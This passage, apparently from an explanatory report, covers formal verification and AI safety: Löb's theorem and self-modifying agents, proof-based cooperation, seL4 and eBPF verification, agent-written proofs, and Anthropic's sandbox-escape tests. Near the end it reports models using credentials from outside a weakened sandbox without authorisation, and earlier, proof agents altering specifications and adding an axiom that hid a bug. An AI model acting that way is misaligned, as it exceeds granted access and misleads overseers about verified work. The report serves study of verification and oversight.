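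An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this reasoning, because it can't prove that its later self's proofs are sound. It therefore presses the button. The same obstacle prevents it from approving a good successor, and a remedy should allow that approval without also allowing the agent to put off its task forever.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a chain of systems. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such handovers the agent is using ZFC and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with a higher system only postpones the problem. An agent that started with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would reach ZFC in less than 12 days. Each successor also has a weaker proof system than its predecessor.

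A construction by Fallenstein removes the limit on the number of handovers. It is an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next one sound, but only for statements of the form "for every number n, ψ(n) is true", where a program can check ψ(n) for each n. "For every n, the AI has not destroyed the world by step n" has this form if the world is computable. Many safety properties do, so an agent could rewrite itself indefinitely while preserving them.

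The drawback is that agents can't use this trust for goals of other forms. The goal that the button eventually be pressed is a liveness property, so the agent can't use the new trust to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares also extend the method to agents that maximise reward, provided that the rewards are computable and count for less and less in the distant future.

Other researchers replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it proves more theorems. Its probabilities work like betting odds that no efficient strategy can exploit for unlimited gain at limited risk. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later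 probability being above 95 per cent, is at least 95 per cent.

Paradoxical sentences remain, such as "the future probability of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor should give it a very low probability on that condition. But if the condition is only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs, which avoids the contradiction but makes its trust in them approximate. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", which is a serious gap for an agent that will replace itself tomorrow.

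Using probabilities isn't enough to avoid the paradoxes either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to get around the Löbian obstacle, suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Demski and colleagues ask instead when an agent would *want* to modify itself. Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from their original beliefs and not from beliefs updated on what they have observed. The authors prove, in what they call a mathematical sketch, that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The assumptions are strong:

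- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
- The environment rewards what the agent does and not how it reaches its decisions.
- The agent knows its own decision procedure, and its choices in different situations don't work against one another.
- The agent's estimate of how good its best action will be is at least as high as if it already knew which action that was.

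The paper compares the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns stability, not safety. An agent with harmful goals could satisfy the assumptions as well as one with good goals, and would have equally little reason to change.

The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine can't prove that a new version using the same proof system is consistent. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying unchanged, because it can't rule out that its current proof system is inconsistent. If it were, the unchanged machine might later accept a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible action.

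Present-day agents that edit their own code avoid the obstacle by not requiring proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that favour modified versions with higher scores on programming benchmarks. It reports that an agent's score is a poor predictor of how well its further modifications will do, which is a more immediate problem for such agents than Löb's theorem.

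### Agents that cooperate on proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that play once and can read each other's source code.

A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this is safe but fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could also simulate its opponent, but if both do this, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

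Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each waits for a proof about the other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ now mean "PA proves". The match goes as follows:

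1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately.
3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both proofs exist, so both FairBots cooperate.

To approve a successor, agent A had to show that if T proves a sentence, the sentence is true, even for false sentences such as "deletion is safe". The FairBots need this only for the sentence that says they cooperate, and their own rule guarantees it, because they cooperate whenever that sentence has a proof.

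FairBot belongs to a restricted class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. PrudentBot, another modal agent, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof it may use the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone.

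An algorithm can determine what any two modal agents will do against each other. It works out their actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts a statement as provable at one level if it is true at every lower level. At level 0 every statement counts as provable, because there are no lower levels. The agents' real actions are those on which the levels settle. The table gives the action of the first agent in each match:

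| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 2 and above | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

PrudentBot takes one level longer because its second proof assumes that PA is consistent. That assumption is false at level 0, where everything counts as provable, so level 0 can't provide a counterexample to the claim that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

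The levels always settle, because as they rise a statement can stop counting as provable but can never start again. Once a level changes nothing, no later level changes anything. If a match involves k statements about provability, the actions settle by level k. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program based on the same logic.

### Can agents learn from each other's source code?

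Each of the two FairBots proves from the other's code that its opponent will cooperate. This contradicts a post on the forum LessWrong, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, which argues that one agent can't reliably find out how another makes decisions by reading its code, even if the two are copies.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program. FairBot doesn't need one, because it defects whenever it finds no proof. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, although it may defect against some opponents that would have cooperated.

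Two FairBots can also cooperate without being copies of each other, because a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent behaves. Their programmers can use different languages, and the FairBots can even use different proof systems, provided that these have enough in common.

A real FairBot can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues suggest a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Such agents still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but the search could take far too long in practice. The agents must also be certain that the code they read is the code their opponent is running.

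Guarantees that hold among modal agents can fail against other programs. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can, because JustBot cooperates with it while it defects. If an agent can meet arbitrary programs, a proof that it is safe among modal agents isn't enough.

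### Self-modification as an operator

Gumbau Mezquita extends the undecidability argument from fixed agents to agents that change. An *update operator* Φ is a computable function that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. Φ must be behavioural, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions. The question is whether a program that has a property P, such as safety, still has it after the update.

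The theorem requires P and Φ to meet these conditions:

- A program that never answers lacks P, and still lacks it after the update.
- Some program has P and loses it in the update.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update *preserves* its status, meaning that the program and its next version either both have P or both lack it. Whether the update preserves a program's status depends only on the function the program computes, so status preservation is itself a behavioural property. It is also non-trivial, because the update preserves the status of the program that never answers but not that of the program that loses P, so Rice's theorem applies.

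The theorem is correct, but its definition of preservation also includes unsafe programs that stay unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already *known* to be safe will still be safe after the update. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, P is the property of answering every input, and the update produces a program that answers at most input 0. No updated program has P, so for every program known to have P, an algorithm can correctly answer that the update destroys P.

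The conclusion does hold for some other operators. Suppose a mail agent is safe if it answers every message and never replies 0, the action that deletes the archive. An update adds 2 to every odd reply and changes every even reply to 0. Suppose also that, on receiving message m, the agent runs program p on input x for m steps, then replies 2 if p has stopped and 1 otherwise. This agent is safe because it always replies 1 or 2. The updated agent replies 0 if p has stopped and 3 otherwise, so it is safe exactly when p never stops on x. Therefore, no algorithm can predict, for every safe agent, whether this update will make it unsafe.

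Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The same operator provides a counterexample. Under it, an agent that answers every message with 1 has successors that answer with 3, 5, 7 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but every version is safe because adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number. The operator satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, since it makes the agent that always replies 2 unsafe. The mistake is again one of quantifiers, because the claim is about a single sequence of versions and the theorem covers all programs together.

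### Supervisors of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on never produces a guarantee. To judge everything a general AI might do, the supervisor must itself be a general AI that modifies itself. No algorithm can then certify that it will remain a good supervisor, and the same is true of its own supervisor. A finite chain of supervisors therefore ends with an uncertified one, and in an infinite chain no supervisor is certified. A weaker supervisor doesn't help, on this argument, because it sees only part of the agent's behaviour, and the agent can misbehave in the rest.

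The claim about weaker supervisors holds for those that only observe an agent's responses to a finite list of inputs fixed in advance. For any such list, one can write an agent that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. But a supervisor can also read the agent's code or check a proof about it. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and the program that checks it can be far simpler than the agent. The checker doesn't need to modify itself, so the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to it.

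It may also be possible to certify a supervisor that is a general AI, because the undecidability result doesn't rule out a proof about one particular supervisor. Someone still has to trust the proof system and the last checker in the chain. This is Yampolskiy's regress, which limits how certain we can be but doesn't come from undecidability.

### Updates that carry a proof

A mail assistant could consist of a large, replaceable program that handles the mail and a small checker that never changes. The assistant may propose any new version of the large program. The checker installs it only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the new version will never delete the archive and can't alter or bypass the checker. Otherwise the old version stays. Software engineers call this approach proof-carrying code.

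If the first version is safe, T is sound and the checker works, every later version is safe. The assistant can keep changing forever, and nobody has to predict which updates it will propose. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to this assistant because the theorem requires an update that turns some safe program into an unsafe one, which the assistant's update rule never does.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses such systems but objects that checking each update carries no general guarantee of correctness. Yet a valid proof in a sound system does guarantee correctness for the version it covers, and checking the proof always finishes. The system is incomplete, however. It rejects some safe updates, such as the mail agent that looks for a contradiction in T, and it may reject many useful ones because nobody can find a proof. The paper rightly counts this as a drawback. The assistant also has to keep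 using its old version until the check finishes, or it would act for a time under an unverified version.

The Löbian obstacle returns if the assistant tries to replace the checker. A new checker that uses T will approve future updates based on proofs in T, and T can't prove in general that these proofs are reliable. The designers could keep the checker fixed. Alternatively, they could use Fallenstein's sequence of systems, because "never deletes the archive" has the required form.

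The designers could also add a separate rule that lets the assistant install a new checker if it proves that the new one accepts only proofs the old one would accept. The assistant could then switch to a faster checker without having to prove that T is sound. It still can't prove this, so its designers have to take responsibility for assuming it.

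## Systems that have been proved correct, and what the proof covers

A mail assistant that accepts only updates with a proof of safety is practical only if people can write such proofs for programs of useful size. They have done so for whole operating-system kernels. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and separates other programs from one another, so a single fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer.

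### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a very small kernel that leaves most services, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always follows its specification, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proof. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states the effect of each request a program can make, without saying how the kernel produces it.
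2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is the kernel itself.

A *refinement* proof connects each description to the one above it. It defines a relation between the states of the two versions and shows that whenever the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can take one that leads to a related state. By induction, the C code never does anything that the abstract specification doesn't allow.

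Most of the work went into *invariants*, statements that hold at the start and that every operation preserves. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

The seL4 team also proved that the kernel finishes handling every request, so it can't get stuck in an infinite loop. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish, but seL4 is a single program, and its designers made it easier to verify. For example, the kernel runs with interrupts mostly disabled, which leaves fewer possible orders of events to consider.

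The correctness proof for the seL4 kernel doesn't require the programs that run on it to be verified. All it assumes about them is that they may change any memory they have access to, in any way, so it covers faulty and malicious programs too. It may be undecidable what such programs will do, but the theorem about the kernel doesn't depend on that.

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods. The proof is 200,000 lines long, and the kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, states that the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. Other uses of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects before the verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144.

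Later proofs for some versions of the seL4 kernel also show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, and that programs can't read or change one another's data without permission. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but it reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is good evidence that the proof reduced defects, although the unverified parts may also be harder to get right.

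### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the theorems hold. These are the main ones:

- The assembly code (about 340 lines for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
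- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers know the last assumption is false, because one program can learn about another from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes work towards a proof that seL4 also blocks these timing channels if the hardware provides the necessary functions.

The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. By Gödel's second theorem, the logic can't prove its own consistency, but the developers expect the assumptions about hardware and low-level code to cause far more trouble.

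Even if every assumption holds, the specification may be wrong. The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues concede that a verified kernel may contain precisely the bugs in its specification, but they argue that the abstract specification is easier to analyse than the C code because it is a third of the size and uses simpler concepts. The team still tests verified code to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

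### Judging programs that strangers submit

Verification is harder for Linux than it was for seL4, because Linux has to check programs that its developers have never seen. Users can extend the Linux kernel with small programs in a language called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. Before such a program runs, a verifier in the kernel follows its possible paths and rejects it unless they all appear safe. The verifier also rejects any program it hasn't finished checking after a million instructions, so it always reaches a decision.

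It also rejects some safe programs. Like the simplest method for bounding a neural network, it tracks a range for each value and loses the relations between values. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposal to change the verifier, gives an example:

1. The program takes a random number and turns it into either 0 or −1.
2. A second operation turns this into either 0 or −134.
3. If the result is negative, the program tests whether it equals −136. If it does, the program reads a register that has no value yet, which is forbidden.

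The result is never −136, so the program is safe. But after the second step the verifier records only a range and a pattern of possible bits, and both allow −136. So it follows a path that the program can never take, finds the forbidden read, and rejects the program. *Rex*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues, counts such rejections among the significant usability problems of eBPF. Developers have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

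### Which programs a gatekeeper has to admit

A gatekeeper can leave out some safe programs and still admit all those that people need. Pérez-Acle makes this precise in Theorem 4. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let O be the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set A of programs it admits contains all of O and nothing outside P. The theorem has two parts:

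- A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can succeed exactly when some decidable set A contains all of O and nothing outside P.
- A gatekeeper that may keep a program waiting for ever can succeed exactly when some confirmable set A does so.

The first part holds because a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is itself an algorithm that decides A. Conversely, if an algorithm decides a suitable A, the gatekeeper can run it. The proof of the second part is the same, with "confirms" in place of "decides".

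If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, then O equals P, so A must also equal P. This is impossible if P is undecidable and the gatekeeper must always answer. The gatekeeper's task can become possible if it has to admit fewer programs. Suppose an office needs only scripts that sort mail, and all of them use the same five harmless commands. The gatekeeper can admit every script that contains only those commands and reject the rest, including many safe scripts that the office doesn't need.

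How much a list leaves out depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle tested some very simple lists on finite models, which are machines with a few states. The list for safety includes a model only if none of its states performs the forbidden action. It never includes an unsafe model, but it omits safe models in which only unreachable states perform that action. It included 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. The list for confidentiality, which includes only models that publish nothing, covered 35.3 per cent of the confidential models with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five.

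An algorithm can classify every finite model exactly, so undecidability does not explain these losses. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Better methods, which give a verdict only on sound evidence, settled the safety of 98.2 per cent of them without an error. These programs are tiny, so the figure may not carry over to longer ones.

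### Programs that arrive with a proof

The mail assistant that installs only updates with a valid proof uses proof-carrying code, an approach that George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. The sender has the hard task of finding the proof, and the receiver doesn't have to trust the sender. In the terms of Theorem 4, A is the set of programs that have a valid proof, and this set is confirmable.

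Sun proposes to combine this approach with the eBPF verifier. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it sends the unresolved question to a solver outside the kernel. In the example, the solver looks for a proof that the result can't be −136 at that point, and the kernel checks the proof before it continues. That proof has 715 steps. Such solvers can have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000.

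With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took up to three seconds to check. An abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) compares this design with others that move more of the verification out of the kernel.

A small checker reduces the code that users have to trust, but the rest of the verifier still matters. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that some of the verifier's operations are unsound by themselves, although a later step corrects their errors. eBPF programs also call kernel helper functions that the verifier doesn't examine, so a verified program can still do damage through a faulty helper.

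### Checking an answer instead of a program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a method that requires no proof about the program at all. Their *program checker* examines each answer as the program produces it. Suppose a program P always halts and is supposed to solve some problem, such as multiplying matrices. Given P, an input x and a number k, the checker must meet two conditions:

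- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer on x with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If program P gives the right answer on input x but wrong answers on other inputs, the checker may either accept or reject the answer on x. The checker may run P on other inputs, but the rest of its work should take much less time than solving the problem. Otherwise, the checker could simply be a second program for the same task, perhaps with the same bugs.

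For example, suppose P claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² operations, whereas multiplying the matrices the usual way takes about n³. If C has a single wrong entry, say in the fifth column, the two results differ whenever the fifth entry of r is 1, which happens half the time. Other errors are at least as likely to be caught. After 20 comparisons, each with a new random r, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

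Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only checks one answer, not everything P might do. The method requires a task where we can define a correct answer and recognise it with little computation. It works for multiplying matrices but not for writing a business plan, because nobody can state exactly what makes a plan correct.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Mathematical proof is well suited to language models, even though they may make mistakes or try to deceive their users, because a proof checker examines every step. In 2026, AI agents used proof checkers to produce proofs far longer than any person could check by hand.

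Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

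In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification relies on. Their proof uses a different argument.

As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader can skip these millions of lines but has to confirm that the final theorem states the right thing. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it has to define whole families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A statement about software can be longer still.

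### A kernel verified in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. Their proof covers more of the system than the original seL4 proof did:

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
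| Size of the proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Work on the proof | About 20 person-years | 102 days, by two researchers and their agents |
| Design | Made for verification | Existing kernel with few changes |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Boot and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved correct |
| Compiler | Assumed correct | No assumption, since the proof covers the compiled code |

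The agents cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud computer rental. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, including some that would crash the kernel. They also found a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, which they had used to describe the hardware.

Under one of their theorems, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages on the screen. This holds however the eight cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails at any moment. It is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. The researchers ran the system to confirm that it does print something.

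Jilk's objection that every change to the code requires a new proof is also weaker when proofs take little work. The xv6 developers moved to a new version of the kernel's source 26 times. For the 25 updates they could measure, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs, and at most 12.2 hours. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* adds to this evidence with a system that combines language models with proof tools and proves up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

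The people involved now have to spend their effort on the theorem statements. The theorem about the screen depends on the processor model and about 4,600 lines of definitions written for the project, and an error in those definitions could make the theorem worthless. This nearly happened with another theorem, meant to show that files survive a crash. The agents' version assumed that every restart returned the disk to its original state, so it proved nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers noticed only when they asked whether the work was finished.

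Agents also changed specifications to make proofs easier. One altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. Some of these errors are caught automatically. Rocq, the proof assistant used for xv6, can list every axiom behind a theorem, and a specification that is too weak usually makes a later proof fail. But no later proof depends on the final theorem, so a person has to read that theorem.

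These results make proof-carrying code much more practical for a gatekeeper that reads AI-written scripts, because the AI could write the proof along with the script. Undecidability means that some safe scripts would still have no proof. In practice, stating the rule may be harder, since "never delete the archive" has to cover every command and every program that could destroy a file. xv6 is also tiny compared with Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and the project took a great deal of human design work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state them.

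No comparable proof exists for the neural network inside an AI agent, because nobody has a specification of a good reply, but a verified kernel can confine the agent. On xv6, users can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the proof shows that the program can't change any files except those already open to it. Once the program starts, the theorem places no limit on what appears on the screen until the next restart, since the program might print a fake command prompt. An AI agent in this sandbox could therefore still deceive the person who reads its output.

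### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend proofs to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof, or a proved limit on the probability of harm.

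In 2024 the British funding agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this purpose.

Suppose an AI controls a water heater, and the water must never exceed 90 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a minute when the heater is on, and doesn't rise when it is off. A simple device reads the thermometer once a minute and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the water is at 88 degrees or above. If the water starts below 90 degrees, it never exceeds 90, because it can't pass 90 within a minute from below 88, and it can't rise at all from 88 or above. The proof holds whatever the AI does, so we don't need to verify the AI.

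But the water may still boil if the switch sticks or the thermometer is faulty. The proof would remain valid, because it concerns the model and not the heater.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the argument that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson argues that we have no model of cells or minds that is nearly good enough for the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI that helps to create a pathogen or manipulates people. Even with a perfect model, we would need precise data about the present state of the world, and someone would have to inspect the actual machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

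Supporters can reply that a cautious world model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. A proof that assumes the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute still holds if the water actually warms by 1.3. The model can also allow for several possibilities when we don't know which is true.

In their work on xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies, even though engineers design computers to be predictable. In one case, the disk in the model carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the emulated disk sometimes changed the order. The researchers changed the model to allow any order and repaired the proof. They could do this because they could list what a disk might do, whereas nobody can list everything a person might do after a conversation with an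 AI.

### Rules for actions and hopes for outcomes

Jilk distinguishes verification from validation, which the phrase "verified safe" can conflate. *Verification* means determining whether an agent's actions follow a rule, and his theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for every agent. *Validation* means determining whether following the rule leads to good outcomes. Jilk argues that validation would require a complete model of the physical world and of human psychology and society. Even our best physical theories allow only limited prediction, because small differences in starting conditions can grow into large ones.

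If we write the rule "never kill a human" as a list of forbidden methods, the list will never be complete, and an agent that gains from a death may find a method that isn't on it. If we instead forbid the agent to cause a death, we have to define "cause", which is no easier.

Jilk also warns against proofs about an agent's intentions. An agent could contain a component that only ever outputs "choose a good action", and this would be easy to prove. But the rest of the agent would decide what counts as a good action and how to carry it out, so the proof would guarantee nothing about what the agent does.

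The difficulty of proving outcomes is separate from undecidability. The device that controls the heater is simple enough that we can decide every question about its behaviour, but we still can't prove that the water will never boil, because the switch might stick. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't determine whether it will. Restricting the agent's programs helps with undecidability, but improving the world model requires measurements and tests.

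Jilk concludes that people should stop talking about certainty when they discuss the safety of general AI. This is right for outcomes in the physical world, where even the seL4 developers claim no absolute guarantees. But a conditional proof is still useful, because it replaces a question about thousands of lines of code with a short list of assumptions that people can test one at a time. How useful it is depends on the rule. A limit on daily bank transfers concerns entries in a computer system, so the model can closely match the outcome. A rule against manipulating customers depends on what happens in their minds, and we have no model of that which could support a proof.

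## A developer's safety claim that rests on tests

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave, so developers base their safety claims mainly on tests. A recent example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026. The company rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as low and reports how often the model used something outside its sandbox during tests. Neither statement covers every input the model might receive.

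### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine can apply for Mythos. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) summarises the safety claim that high-stakes risks from misalignment remain low and that the model did at least as well as Anthropic's other recent models on most measures of alignment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

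"Low" is a judgement that Anthropic doesn't calculate from the sandbox figures. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". In September, it raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mythos 5 therefore had a lower risk rating than Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5 used something from outside the sandbox about thirteen times as often. Anthropic may have measured the 39 per cent after it gave the June rating. Anthropic's April risk update for an earlier model (Anthropic, 2026) also considers how people use the model and what happened with previous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes".

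*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Each scenario gives the model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 sandbox environments and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

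Siren distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. The 3.1 per cent probably belongs to the second, since it matches the description and lies between the other two:

| Behaviour | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reaches outside the sandbox, or tries to | 21 to 32 per cent for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |
| Uses something it finds there | 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 39 per cent for Mythos 5 |
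| Uses it without reasonable authorisation | 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 |

The reported rate of misbehavior therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. A developer could accurately report that recent models cross the boundary in up to a third of scenarios or that they misbehave in about one in a hundred.

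None of these figures could support a claim about all inputs. "The model never uses anything outside its sandbox" is a safety property, so a single recorded violation refutes it. A rate of 3.1 per cent across 1,700 scenarios is about 53 violations, so Anthropic's claim has to be about how often violations happen.

If each of 1,700 scenarios ran once and the results were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 3.1 per cent would be about 2.3 to 4 per cent. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is well within that range, so it is not evidence of a real difference between the models. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many scenarios share an environment, and a model that finds a weakness in one environment may use it in every scenario there. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is still far too large to be chance.

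### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer fixes the problem, runs n new tests and sees no failures. If the model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the record at the 95 per cent level is the one for which this chance is 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

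The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. If the failure rate were higher than that, 3,000 clean tests would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below one in 1,000.

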